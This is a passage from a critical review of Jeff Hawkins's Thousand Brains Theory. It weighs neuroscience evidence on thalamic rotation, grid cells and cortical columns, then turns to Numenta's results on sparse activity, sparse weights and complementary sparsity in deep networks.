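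The evidence that V2 can work in parallel with V1 is weaker than the wiring suggests. In a 1989 study, Pascal Girard and Jean Bullier silenced V1 in monkeys by cooling it, and almost all the V2 cells they recorded stopped responding to visual stimuli. The direct input may still influence V2 while V1 is working, but it doesn't seem strong enough for V2 to recognise objects alone.

Hawkins and colleagues cite border-ownership cells as evidence that early regions represent whole objects. These cells, found in V1 and V2, respond more strongly to an edge when the object it belongs to lies on one particular side, so they must receive information from beyond their own small part of the view. This preference appears too quickly for feedback from higher regions to fully explain it. But separating an object from its background is much easier than telling a cup from a bowl, so these cells don't show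 that a column in V1 has recognised a particular object.

### How the thalamus could rotate its signals

When someone tilts their head 20 degrees while reading, their eyes rotate back only slightly. The text reaches the retina at an angle, yet it still looks level. For a column to use what it has learned about text, the brain has to rotate the features back to their usual angle. It has to rotate the movement signal too, because eyes that follow a line of text now move diagonally relative to the head. It also has to apply the opposite rotation to commands that leave the column, converting them from the object's directions to the body's.

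For incoming movements, the correction is:

*d*(object) = *R* × *d*(body)

Here *d* is the movement and *R* is a rotation that undoes the object's tilt. If a cup has fallen onto its right side, *R* turns every movement 90 degrees anticlockwise, so layer 6 treats a movement of 3 cm straight up as 3 cm to the left across the cup.

Hawkins and colleagues propose that the thalamus rotates incoming sensory signals. The rotation has to be fast, and each column needs its own, because one fingertip can turn while another stays still. The thalamus is convenient because nearly all sensory input already passes through it. Cells in layer 6b, the deepest part of the column, represent the sensor's orientation relative to the object and signal which rotation to apply. The inner ear can also signal that the head has tilted. Outgoing commands don't pass through the thalamus on their way to the movement centres,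 so in the theory layer 5 rotates them.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that each relay cell in the thalamus acts as a multiplexer, a switch that receives several inputs and passes on one at a time. In the textbook view, each relay cell passes on the signals of a single retinal cell.

They illustrate this with a patch of seven retinal cells, one in the centre and six in a ring around it, and seven relay cells in the same layout. It helps to name the outer cells after positions on a clock face. When the head is upright, a vertical line activates the retinal cells at 12 o'clock, the centre and 6 o'clock, and each relay cell copies the retinal cell in its own position. If the retina turns 60 degrees clockwise, the line falls on the retinal cells at 10 o'clock, the centre and 4 o'clock instead. The outer relay cells keep the output the same by switching inputs:

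| Relay cell | Input when upright | Input after a 60° clockwise turn | Input after a 60° anticlockwise turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 o'clock | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 o'clock | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 o'clock | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 o'clock | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 o'clock | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 o'clock | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Centre | Centre | Centre | Centre |

In all three cases, the relay cells at 12 o'clock, the centre and 6 o'clock are active, so the column receives a vertical line.

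A child could learn these switches by tilting their head while looking at something. If the same relay cells stay active during the tilt, Hebbian learning connects them to the retinal cells that have just become active. The brain could then apply the rotation to any object, including one it has never seen at that angle.

A ring of six cells can only rotate an image in steps of 60 degrees. To correct a 20-degree tilt, the thalamus would need larger patches and relay cells with more inputs. The scheme also rotates an image only within its own plane. When a cup turns on its base, some parts come into view and others disappear, so rearranging the retina's signals cannot restore the earlier view.

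### What recordings and anatomy show

The multiplexer needs relay cells with several retinal inputs, and Hawkins and colleagues say they deduced this before they found a study that reported it. Hammer, Monavarfeshani and colleagues traced 71 retinal axons with electron microscopy in *Multiple Retinal Axons Converge onto Relay Cells in the Adult Mouse Thalamus* (2015). In the clusters of synapses they reconstructed, usually three to eight axons contacted the same dendrite, and sometimes more than a dozen did. Earlier recordings had suggested that each relay cell receives input from only one or two retinal cells.

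These extra inputs may have little effect. Hammer and colleagues found that the endings in such clusters had about half as many sites for releasing chemical signals as those in simpler synapses, and said the clusters' influence might be negligible. Researchers also still disagree about how many inputs a relay cell receives. According to preLights, a site that discusses new biology preprints, some structural and tracing studies suggest that up to 90 retinal cells can connect to one relay cell, while a later study found limited convergence. None of this evidence shows a relay cell switching between inputs, which is the essential part of the proposal.

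*Orientation Constancy in Neurons of Monkey Visual Cortex* (Sauvan and Peterhans, 1999) provides a more direct test of the rotation. Sauvan and Peterhans tilted one monkey by 25 or 30 degrees and were able to measure which edge angle each neuron preferred in 51 of 117 neurons. Hawkins and colleagues emphasise that some cells as early as V1 kept the same preference relative to the outside world, which suggests a correction before the neocortex. But most V1 cells did not compensate for the tilt, while about 40% of those in the visual areas just beyond V1 did. Sauvan and Peterhans concluded that the correction happens early within the cortex.

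If the thalamus had already rotated the image, most V1 cells should have compensated, but only a few did. The theory might explain this, because it predicts that cells will follow an object's orientation only when the animal is looking at something it recognises, and a plain edge might not count. But in that case, the few V1 cells that did compensate are poor evidence for the theory too.

Later work found a strong effect much further up the visual hierarchy, in area IT. In *Object representation in a gravitational reference frame*, Emonds, Srinath and colleagues (2023) recorded from IT while monkeys sat tilted 25 degrees to either side. Of 52 neurons with a consistent preference for an object's orientation, 63% kept it relative to gravity, 21% kept it relative to the retina and the rest fitted both. A simple decoder could recover either kind of orientation from the whole group with at least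 97% accuracy. The brain evidently corrects for head tilt, but much of the correction is relative to gravity rather than the object, and information about the uncorrected angle still reaches IT.

Hawkins and colleagues also point to people who wear glasses that turn their view upside down and adapt within about a week. Their adaptation shows that the brain can learn a new transformation and apply it to everything they see, but it doesn't show where the learning takes place.

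The thalamus may have other jobs that explain its heavy wiring. In *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning*, Worden, Bennett and Neacsu (2021) propose that it works like a blackboard where different regions of the neocortex combine their partial conclusions about what is where. They list several other theories, including that it controls attention or checks predictions, and doubt that it has only one function. The large loop between the neocortex and the thalamus is therefore only weak support for rotation.

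### A logo on a cup

The theory's account of composite objects starts with a person who knows a logo and then sees it on a cup. They learn the combination in a few glances without relearning the logo. The simplest explanation is that the brain stores one rule for placing the whole logo:

*p*(cup) = *s* × *R* × *p*(logo) + *t*

Here *p*(logo) is a point on the logo, *p*(cup) is the matching point on the cup, *s* is the logo's relative size, *R* is its rotation and *t* is its position. Hawkins and colleagues first assumed that *s*, *R* and *t* would be enough, but no single set of values fits a logo that bends in the middle or grows larger towards one end, and people learn such a logo just as easily as an undistorted one.

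They concluded that the brain learns the match one location at a time. Suppose a 6 cm logo runs to the right for 3 cm and then turns straight down. Measured from the logo's starting point, four glances would give these links:

| Distance along the logo | Location on the cup | Logo's rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1 cm right | 0° |
| 2 cm | 2 cm right | 0° |
| 4 cm | 3 cm right, 1 cm down | 90° clockwise |
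| 5 cm | 3 cm right, 2 cm down | 90° clockwise |

A single rule based on the first two glances would put the third point 4 cm to the right, off the logo.

Two columns make these links, one in a lower region and one in a higher region, both with input from the same part of the retina. The lower column recognises the logo and the higher one recognises the cup. Layer 3 of the lower column sends the logo's identity to layer 4 of the higher column, which stores it as a feature at the current location on the cup. This identity signal resembles the "name" that a region sent upwards in On Intelligence, but it stands for an object instead of a sequence.

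In the other direction, layer 6 of the higher column sends a signal to layer 6 of the lower one, linking the location on the cup to the matching location on the logo. The axon carrying this signal also spreads widely through layer 1 and makes neighbouring columns predict the logo too, without specifying their locations on it. The feedback can be more specific than the signal going up, because a logo could be on a cup or a hat, but a familiar cup always has the same logo in the same place.

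No object has a fixed level in this scheme. When a logo includes a picture of a cup, for example, the logo is the whole and the cup is the part.

For this to work, the feedback to layer 6 has to be precise. Hawkins and colleagues say they worked this out first and then found evidence of clustered connections in a 1996 study by Kathleen Rockland and G. W. Drash. That study's title calls the connections "divergent". In her 2022 review, *Notes on Visual Cortical Feedback and Feedforward Connections*, Rockland reports that feedback axons spread widely but often carry small clusters of endings. She also says that the side branches of axons running back to V1 are usually in layer 5, not layer 6, and that the anatomical data needed to explain how feedback works are "woefully lacking".

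*Stream-specific feedback inputs to the primate primary visual cortex* (Federer, Ta'afua and colleagues, 2021) gives stronger support for the wiring. The team labelled axons running from V2 to V1 in macaques and found that the endings were densest near the surface and in the deep layers, including layer 6. The endings formed patches that followed the brain's separate channels for different visual attributes. So the feedback reaches the right layer and is fairly precise, but nobody has shown that it links a location on one object to a location on another.

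### What could refute the proposals?

Hawkins and colleagues make four main predictions that researchers could test:

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| When an animal attends to part of an object, two neighbouring regions represent different objects, the part and the whole. | The lower region represents only simple features of the part. |
| Feedback forms synapses in layer 6 only between columns that receive input from overlapping patches of the retina or skin. | These synapses also link columns with unrelated input. |
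| A border-ownership cell keeps firing when a familiar object rotates, but stops when a plain striped pattern rotates. | The cell stops firing in both cases. |
| Most relay cells have several inputs that can make them fire, and some mechanism enables one at a time. | Relay cells have only one effective input, or combine several at once. |

A 2021 study by Tom Franken and John Reynolds partly tested the third prediction. It found some signs that border-ownership cells tolerate rotation, but it used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusive test needs objects without this symmetry.

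The fourth prediction is the riskiest, because neurons don't normally switch inputs on and off in this way. If it is wrong, the thalamus might still rotate signals by another method, or the neocortex might rotate them. The idea that regions link parts to wholes could still be true in either case, but it would need a new explanation of how the brain compares the orientations of the part and the whole.

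That account is incomplete. The higher column has to learn the logo's orientation relative to the cup, which stays the same when the cup turns. If the logo appears to the eye at 120 degrees and the cup at 30, the difference is 90 degrees. If the cup then turns by 20 degrees, the angles become 140 and 50, and the difference is still 90. Hawkins and colleagues think the thalamus calculates this difference, because many parts of the thalamus receive layer 6b signals from two neighbouring levels, but they have no detailed mechanism. The seven-cell circuit might calculate the difference if layer 6b can make relay cells fire in the parts of the thalamus that serve higher regions. They cite some evidence from 2026 that layer 6b can do this, although most researchers believe that layer 6 only adjusts how relay cells respond.

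Scale is an even harder problem. On a logo printed at twice its usual size, a 2 cm eye movement should shift the location in the column's model by only 1 cm. Hawkins and colleagues' "best guess" is that the thalamus makes this adjustment by changing the frequency of a rhythmic signal, which would speed up or slow down path integration.

The team has tested the equivalent of the rotation step in software, which shows that the calculation is useful but not that the thalamus performs it. As of August 2026, they had not tested the theory of composite objects in a computational model. They also haven't settled how a column learns that one object is two, as when someone first opens a stapler and the top half moves. One idea in the *2025/07* thread is that attention first masks the part that isn't moving, and the brain later learns the masked area as a separate object. Another member of the team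 wrote there that they had often discussed how people recognise a song in any key, the example Hawkins used in 2004, but had never agreed on an answer.

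## Does the brain have the columns and reference frames the theory needs?

According to the thousand-brains theory, cortical columns are copies of one functional unit, each column stores features in a reference frame attached to the object it senses, and layer 6 contains cells similar to grid cells that track locations in that frame. These claims are separate, since columns could all work alike without tracking locations on objects, and they could track locations without using grid cells. The evidence is weakest for the grid cells in layer 6.

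### Are columns copies of one unit?

Mountcastle discovered columns by comparing how neurons responded along different paths of his electrode. When he lowered it straight down into the touch area of a cat's cortex, the neurons it passed responded to the same part of the body and the same kind of stimulus, such as a touch on the skin or pressure on deeper tissue. When it went in at a slant, the kind of stimulus the neurons responded to changed abruptly from one block of tissue to the next.

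Later work seemed to support his idea of a uniform neocortex. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The basic uniformity in structure of the neocortex*, counted about 110 neurons in a narrow strip through the full depth of the cortex, in almost every area and species they examined. The exception was V1 in primates, which had more than twice as many. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, where cells came to respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, as cells in V1 do. But the map of angles was less orderly than in V1, so the input didn't fully determine how the circuit developed.

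Horton and Adams (2005) rejected the column as a basic unit in *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. They discussed ocular dominance columns, patches of V1 in which cells favour one eye. Only some species have these columns, which can vary between members of a species or even within one animal's V1. Horton and Adams found no visual ability that depended on them.

Part of the dispute is over what "column" means. In *Confusing cortical columns*, Pasko Rakic (2008) warned that researchers use the word both for strings of cells that form as neurons migrate in the embryo and for groups of adult cells that respond alike. He was commenting on new counts by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who found that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex varied about threefold among primate species.

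Hawkins's theory could still be right despite both findings. It needs a local circuit that repeats across the neocortex, but the circuit need not have sharp borders or a fixed number of cells. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) raise a more serious objection in *The atoms of neural computation*. They suggest that the neocortex has a varied set of basic operations, like the instruction set of a microprocessor, and combines them differently in different areas. They see little evidence that one uniform circuit could explain the full range of what the cortex does.

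This question is hard to settle from anatomy. Textbooks, for example, long described motor cortex as lacking layer 4, which is where the cortex combines features with locations according to the Thousand Brains Theory. *A genuine layer 4 in motor cortex with prototypical synaptic circuit connectivity* (Yamawaki et al., 2014) then reported cells in mouse motor cortex with the connections typical of layer 4. That helps Hawkins's case, though similar wiring doesn't prove that two areas perform the same computation. The anatomy supports the view that cortical circuits are related, but Hawkins needs more than that to extend a theory of touch to language.

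### Grid-like signals in people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most of the human evidence for grid cells comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The method relies on the fact that grid cells in the same module share an orientation. Their firing fields line up along three axes, 60 degrees apart. Moving along an axis, in either direction, may therefore produce a slightly different total signal from moving between two axes:

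*S*(θ) = *a* + *b* × cos[6 × (θ − φ)]

Here θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the grid, *a* is the average signal and *b* is the size of the effect. If φ is 10 degrees, the signal peaks at 10, 70, 130, 190, 250 and 310 degrees. Researchers usually estimate φ from part of the data and look for the six peaks in the rest. They also check that patterns with four, five or seven peaks fit less well.

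In *Evidence for grid cells in a human memory network*, Doeller, Barry and Burgess (2010) found this six-fold signal in the entorhinal cortex and in parts of the parietal, temporal and frontal cortex as people moved around a virtual arena. *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code* (Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens, 2016) replaced the arena with pictures of a bird whose neck and legs changed length. Each combination of lengths was a point in an abstract two-dimensional space, and each change in the bird's shape was a movement in some direction. The six-fold signal appeared again, including in the frontal cortex.

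*Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists similar results for smells and social rank. It also describes an experiment in which people compared newly learned words for objects that differed in size and sound. In that experiment, the grid-like signal was in the entorhinal cortex, while frontal and cingulate areas represented the distance between words. So the neocortex does not show a grid-like signal in every such task.

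A six-fold signal shows that activity in a region varies with direction as it would if the region contained grid cells, but it can't show that any single neuron fires in a grid. Each measurement typically combines hundreds of thousands of neurons, and cells that simply preferred six evenly spaced directions could produce the same signal. An ordinary scan also can't distinguish layer 6 from layer 3 or show whether each column has its own location signal. In 2013, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found more direct evidence when they recorded grid-like firing from single neurons in patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Some of those neurons were in the cingulate cortex, but none of this work found grid cells in the primary sensory areas.

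Hawkins and colleagues consider a 2025 preprint by Yu, Vaidya and colleagues the most notable recent result. It reports grid-like responses in the parietal cortex to the positions of coloured circles within a larger object, which are much closer to the theory than responses to a person's position in a room. Hawkins and colleagues say this learned arrangement enabled people to generalise rapidly, but the preprint is titled *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps but lags rapid behavioral transfer*. If the code changed only after people had already transferred what they knew, it probably didn't enable the rapid transfer.

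### Grid cells in the rat's touch cortex

The most direct support for grid cells in a primary sensory area comes from rats. For *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation* (2021), Long and Zhang implanted electrodes in the brain areas that receive touch signals from the hind limb, forelimb and shoulder. Eight rats searched for food in a box one metre square while an overhead camera tracked two lights on each rat's head. The researchers recorded 2,025 cells and classed 72 as grid cells.

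To identify grid cells, Long and Zhang mapped where each cell fired and compared the map with shifted copies of itself. They then rotated the resulting pattern and correlated it with the unrotated version. A triangular grid matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150. The grid score is the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees minus the highest at the other three angles. If the correlations are 0.6 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at 120, and the highest of the other three is 0.05, the score is 0.45. The 72 cells had an average score of 0.55.

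Irregular firing can produce a high score by chance, so the researchers also scored scrambled data. They shifted each cell's entire record of firing by a random amount of time, which kept the rhythm of its firing but broke the link with the rat's position. They did this 100 times per cell, giving 202,500 scrambled maps, and counted a real cell as a grid cell only if its score beat 99% of them. About 1% of cells should pass this test by luck:

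| Type of cell | Among 2,025 cells | Among 461 cells in two more rats, after whisker trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Place cells, which fire in one or a few places | 195 | 43 |
| Border cells, which fire near a wall | 86 | 29 |
| Grid cells | 72 | 17 |
| Head-direction cells | 70 | 15 |
| Expected by chance for each type | About 20 | About 5 |

Chance could therefore account for only about 20 of the 72 grid cells. The excess also came from more than one rat. The supplementary table *Somatosensory Spatial Cell Types* lists 4 to 13 grid cells in each rat, always more than 1% of that rat's recorded cells.

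However, a cell might pass the scrambling test without having a true grid, because a cell that fires in several irregular patches also has a clumpier map than its scrambled versions. To address this, Long and Zhang used a stricter test that moves whole patches around, but they report the result for only three example cells.

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* gives another reason for caution. It reports that neural networks built for object recognition, when shown views of a virtual room, had units that met the criteria for place, border and head-direction cells. Even untrained networks had them. Peer reviewers thought the wider claims were too strong, partly because real spatial cells keep working in the dark. They also noted that the analysis left out grid cells, so the finding casts more doubt on the other three types than on the 72 grid cells.

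Even if all 72 are true grid cells, they don't confirm the theory's central claim. The camera tracked the rat's head in a box, and nobody measured where a paw was on an object. Under the theory, the floor could count as the object, since the paws touch it, but the paws and head move across the floor together. To distinguish paw position from head position, a rat would have to explore an object with its paw while its body stayed still. Another problem is that the grids' spacing averaged 43 cm, so a cup 8 cm wide would span less than a fifth of a cycle.

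In the rat recordings, grid cells were spread across layers 4 to 6 rather than concentrated in layer 6, and head-direction cells tended to be absent from layer 6. In the 2025 theory, however, cells in layer 6b represent the sensor's orientation. Hawkins and colleagues cite other work in which head-direction signals reached layer 6 of mouse V1, so the rat result doesn't rule out the proposal.

Chen and colleagues, including Long and Zhang, later argued that sensory areas may use grid cells to track the parts of an object. They reported that their group had found grid cells in V2 and said this confirmed predictions drawn from Hawkins's theory, although they called the data preliminary. But those cells also responded to the rat's position in a room, and the group had not yet tested how the cells respond to what the rat sees or touches.

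*Sharp Tuning of Head Direction and Angular Head Velocity Cells* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes head-direction cells in touch cortex in more detail. Independent recordings of the grid cells would be more valuable, but Hawkins and colleagues cite no attempt by another group to replicate the original ones.

### Does each column work out its own location?

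Broader evidence indicates that the neocortex has information about an animal's position. *Place Cell-Like Activity in the Primary Sensorimotor and Premotor Cortex* reports that neurons in monkeys' touch and motor areas responded to the animal's place in a room. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a monkey rode towards a grape dispenser while a second monkey watched from another corner. When the researchers swapped the dispenser and the second monkey, the pattern of responses in the motor areas flipped. These neurons evidently represented position relative to things in the room, though not the position of a finger on one of those things.

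The theory also requires each column to update its location by itself, but the evidence is partly against this. For *Spatial Information Encoding Across Multiple Neocortical Regions Depends on an Intact Hippocampus* (2021), Esteves, Chang and colleagues trained eight mice to run on a 150 cm belt with strips of different textures. Four had damage to the hippocampus on both sides. In the healthy mice, 60% of the neocortical cells recorded were selective for a place on the belt, compared with 26% in the damaged group. When the researchers estimated a mouse's position from its neocortical activity, the typical error was 7 cm in the healthy mice and 20 cm in the others.

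Much of the location information in the neocortex therefore seems to depend on the hippocampus. The remaining 26% could reflect what columns compute on their own, but many of those cells fired near the textured strips or the reward, where a direct response to a sensation might be enough to explain the firing. Hawkins could reply that the hippocampus learns new things quickly and passes them to the neocortex more slowly. The mice had at least a month to get used to the belt, but the hippocampus was damaged before training, so the experiment can't show whether the neocortex needs it to learn a location code or to use one. The experiment also covered only cells in layers 2 and 3, and it measured place selectivity, not grids.

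The forum post *Paper: Spatial encoding in visual cortex* quotes the abstract of a study in which V1 and the hippocampus both represented an animal's position along a corridor. Their errors were correlated, and both matched the animal's apparent belief about its position more closely than its actual position. This suggests a close link between the two structures, and a shared signal would explain it more simply than separate calculations in every column.

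Grid cells can also track a sensor, such as the eye, when the animal isn't walking. Chen and colleagues describe monkeys that looked at pictures with their heads held still while their grid cells represented locations in the space they were viewing. This supports Hawkins's idea that the mechanism works for eye movements as well as navigation. But these cells were in the entorhinal cortex, so the finding fits equally well with one central system that supplies locations to the neocortex.

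### Do early sensory areas represent whole objects?

If every column can learn whole objects, the first areas that receive sensory signals should contain information about whole objects. Researchers look for this information by decoding, which means training a program to predict from brain activity what a person or animal is perceiving.

Smith and Goodale (2015), in *Decoding visual object categories in early somatosensory cortex*, scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures without touching anything. A program could use activity in the primary touch area to distinguish categories of familiar objects, but not unfamiliar ones. The thousand-brains theory attributes this to voting between columns for vision and columns for touch.

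The usual explanation is that higher areas identify the object and send the information back down. Scans of blood oxygen are too slow to distinguish between these accounts, because feedback can arrive in a small fraction of a second. In a 2020 study by Heilbron and colleagues, early visual areas represented a letter more clearly when it was part of a word. Hawkins and colleagues also cite this study, which shows that a word affects how a letter is represented but doesn't show that a column in V1 has a model of the word.

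Decoding could also succeed in a brain area that doesn't recognise objects. A program can identify an object from the pixels of a photograph, although no pixel represents the object, and it could do the same with the responses of many V1 columns that each detect only an edge. A better test would be whether one column's activity stays the same as its sensor moves across the object, as the theory predicts for layer 3.

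The recent result that the team emphasises most comes from tree shrews, small mammals related to primates. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (Lanfranchi and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed information about complex objects as early as V2, which is earlier than the standard account of vision, based largely on monkeys, would suggest. But V2 is not the primary visual area, and the researchers could decode objects much less accurately from V2 in monkeys. Some properties, such as the size of the area to which a cell responds, also still increased from one region to the next. The result fits a shorter hierarchy at least as well as it fits the idea that every column holds complete models.

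Recordings of border-ownership cells avoid the problem of slow scans, but they show only that early visual areas help separate an object from its background.

### Why is a decisive test so hard?

In August 2026, Hawkins and colleagues concluded that there was still "no conclusive evidence of object-centric reference frames in all cortical columns". They said there was also no conclusive evidence that grid cells in layer 6 provide these frames.

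The team gives several reasons why the evidence is hard to get. The animal has to be awake and actively exploring an object it already knows well, since the neocortex learns slowly. The object has to be more complex than the striped patterns that vision researchers often use. Grid cells can take minutes of recording to identify, but an animal rarely explores an object for that long. In three dimensions, grid cells don't fire in a regular pattern, so researchers could miss them. And because many active cells together represent a location, researchers have to record a large number at once, in a deep layer that is hard to reach with a microscope. With new methods, researchers can identify grid cells from shorter recordings and image deeper tissue, and the team expects clearer answers in the coming years.

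These are real obstacles, but a supporter could also use them to explain away almost any negative result. The team adds that failing to find grid cells would not disprove the theory's main claims. They proposed grid cells mainly on evolutionary grounds, and columns might track locations in some other way.

That distinction is reasonable. The original argument for location signals doesn't depend on what kind of cell carries them. But without grid cells, the theory would lose its explanation of how a column calculates a location and gives each object its own set of codes. It would also become harder to test, because researchers would no longer know what pattern of firing to look for. A finding that columns contain no information about the sensor's location on a familiar object would be much stronger evidence against the theory, provided the experiment met the team's own conditions.

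### Can other theories explain the same evidence?

The main rival account of object recognition comes from deep networks. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues selected networks for how well they recognised objects and compared them with recordings from monkeys. The last layer of their best network predicted about half of the explainable variation in the responses of IT neurons, although they had built it without fitting it to brain data. The network's middle layer matched V4, an area earlier in the hierarchy, better than the last layer did.

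Hawkins and colleagues object that such models usually pass signals in only one direction, mix up their representations when several objects are in view, and ignore eye movements. These are fair criticisms of the models as complete theories of the neocortex. But researchers can check the models' numerical predictions about thousands of images against real neurons, and they have no comparable way to check Numenta's simulations of columns.

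Rajesh Rao, who developed predictive coding with Ballard in 1999, offers a closer competitor in *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex* (2024). In his model, every area of the neocortex estimates what is out there and what action to take, and predicts the result of the action. Feedback from a higher area changes how the lower one predicts and acts. Rao uses the model to explain how people recognise an object and its parts through eye movements, why the world looks steady as the eyes move, and how the brain learns that one thing is part of another. The model addresses these three problems, as the thousand-brains theory does, without needing a grid-cell system in every column.

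This makes some of Hawkins's evidence less distinctive than it appears. His team points out that signals about movement reach layer 6 even in V1. That counts against theories in which early vision doesn't use such signals, but Rao's theory also predicts them throughout the neocortex.

Silencing higher areas while an animal explores a familiar object could help to separate the two accounts. If a column in a primary sensory area has its own complete model, it should keep tracking its sensor's location on the object. In Rao's model, the lower area would lose the feedback that determines how it predicts, so its tracking should get worse.

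## What did sparsity and active dendrites add to deep networks?

Numenta holds that only a few neurons in the cortex are active at once and that a neuron's dendrites recognise patterns independently. These ideas don't depend on grid cells or reference frames, and from 2019 the company's researchers built both features into ordinary deep networks trained by backpropagation. Sparse activity made small networks more resistant to noise, and sparse networks ran much faster on suitable chips. Dendrites reduced forgetting in simple tests, but only when the network also received a signal identifying the current task.

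In a 2019 Numenta podcast, *Subutai Ahmad on Applying HTM Ideas to Deep Learning*, Ahmad explained why the company changed direction. Numenta had just published its framework paper on grid cells, and he thought it was time to find out whether the neuroscience could improve practical systems. Adding one feature at a time to existing networks looked easier than starting from scratch. He hoped to stop deep networks from losing accuracy when their input is noisy and from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. In the forum thread *Application of HTM in today's ML frameworks*, Numenta acknowledged that it had neglected applications for a couple of years and named SDRs as the obvious place to start.

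### Sparse weights and sparse activity

A network has sparse weights if most of the possible connections between its units are missing, and sparse activity if most units output zero for any given input. The neocortex has both. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021) reports that fewer than 2% of neocortical neurons fire on average for a given input, and that often fewer than 5% of the possible local connections exist. In a standard deep network, at least half the units are usually active, and each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer.

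Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, made weights sparse by setting a random selection of them to zero before training and keeping them there. For sparse activity they used k-winner-take-all, which they adapted from HTM's spatial pooler. Each layer handles an input as follows:

1. Every unit calculates the weighted sum of its inputs.
2. The layer multiplies each sum by a boost factor, which is higher for units that have rarely won.
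3. The *k* units with the highest boosted sums win.
4. The winners output their original sums, without the boost, and all other units output zero.

The boost factor follows the spatial pooler's formula, in which β sets the strength of the correction. If β is 1.5 and 10% of units win each time, a unit that has won 60% of the time gets a factor of 0.47, and one that has never won gets 1.16. If their sums are 2 and 1, the boosted values are 0.94 and 1.16, so the second unit wins and outputs its original sum of 1.

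### Do sparse networks resist noise?

Ahmad and Scheinkman tested their networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and added noise by turning up to half of each image's pixels nearly white. The networks used convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The last column averages the results at 11 noise levels, including none:

| Network | Accuracy on clean digits | Average accuracy across noise levels |
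|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 99.1% | 67.8% |
| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| Dense, two convolutional layers | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 99.1% | 94.3% |

Without noise, the sparse network recognized single spoken words about as accurately as the dense one (96.7% against 96.4%). Across all noise levels, it gave 29% more correct answers.

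The explanation is the same as for SDRs. Random sparse patterns rarely overlap much, so noise is less likely to look like a pattern the unit has learned.

Most of the protection against noise came from sparse activity. When Ahmad and Scheinkman gave the larger sparse network dense weights, its average accuracy on noisy digits fell only from 94.3% to 91.2%. When they kept the weights of its last hidden layer sparse but made all the layer's units active, the average dropped to 64.2%, well below that of the fully dense network.

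It is less clear whether the benefit extends to harder images. Ahmad said on the podcast that the results also held for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but the paper reports results only for digits and speech. In the forum thread *How Can We Be So Dense?*, a user who rebuilt the method found that it helped by only about 2% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the user got equally good protection from dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. The user's experiment was informal, though, and Ahmad and Scheinkman had found that dropout helped their dense networks only modestly.

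In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found independent evidence that noise and sparsity are linked. When they trained networks on noisy data, the units became sparsely active without any rule forcing them to. This supports Numenta's reasoning, but also suggests that developers could get some of the same effect without k-winners.

### Turning zeros into speed

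Sparse networks should also be faster, because a computer can skip any multiplication by zero. Ahmad and Scheinkman's speech network needed 10 to 20 times fewer multiplications between its main layers than the dense version, yet both ran at the same speed. Processors work best on regular blocks of numbers. When the non-zero weights are scattered, the software has to look up where each one is, which can take longer than doing the skipped multiplications.

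Hunter and colleagues solved this problem with complementary sparsity, which packs several sparse filters into one dense filter. They train the network so that no two filters in a group have a non-zero weight in the same position. A small example has three filters with six weights each:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
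| Filter C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Packed filter | 2 (A) | 3 (B) | 4 (C) | 1 (A) | 1 (B) | 2 (C) |
| Input | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Handling the filters separately, zeros included, takes 18 multiplications, while the packed filter takes six. Only two of the inputs are non-zero, so the chip can skip four of those six and calculate 5 × 2 = 10 and 3 × 1 = 3. Using a label on each weight, it adds the 10 to filter A's total and the 3 to filter B's. Each kind of sparsity cuts the work to a third, and together they cut it to a ninth. If 90% of the weights and 90% of the inputs were zero, the work would fall to a hundredth.

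The researchers tested the method on a network that recognises single spoken words. The dense version had about 2.5 million weights, while the sparse one had 128,000 and kept only 10–12% of its units active. Both were 96–97% accurate. The main test used a Xilinx Alveo U250, a data-centre chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task:

| Version | Words per second, one network | Speed-up | Words per second, full chip | Speed-up |
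|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3,049 | – | 12,195 (4 copies) | – |
| Sparse weights | 35,714 | 11.7× | 689,655 (24 copies) | 56.5× |
| Sparse weights and activity | 102,564 | 33.6× | 1,369,863 (20 copies) | 112.3× |

Part of the 112-fold gain comes from the doubly sparse network's smaller size, because the chip could hold 20 copies of it but only four of the dense network. Sparsity may not explain all of the rest. With sparse weights alone, the full chip was 56.5 times faster, although the network had only 20 times fewer weights. This is probably partly because Hunter and colleagues designed circuits specifically for the sparse network, while the dense one ran on the chip maker's general-purpose system.

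Sparsity helped much less on an ordinary processor. On a 24-core Intel Xeon, the best software ran the sparse-weight network two to three times faster than the dense version, and two widely used programs ran it no faster. None of the programs tested could exploit both kinds of sparsity.

### A unit with dendrites

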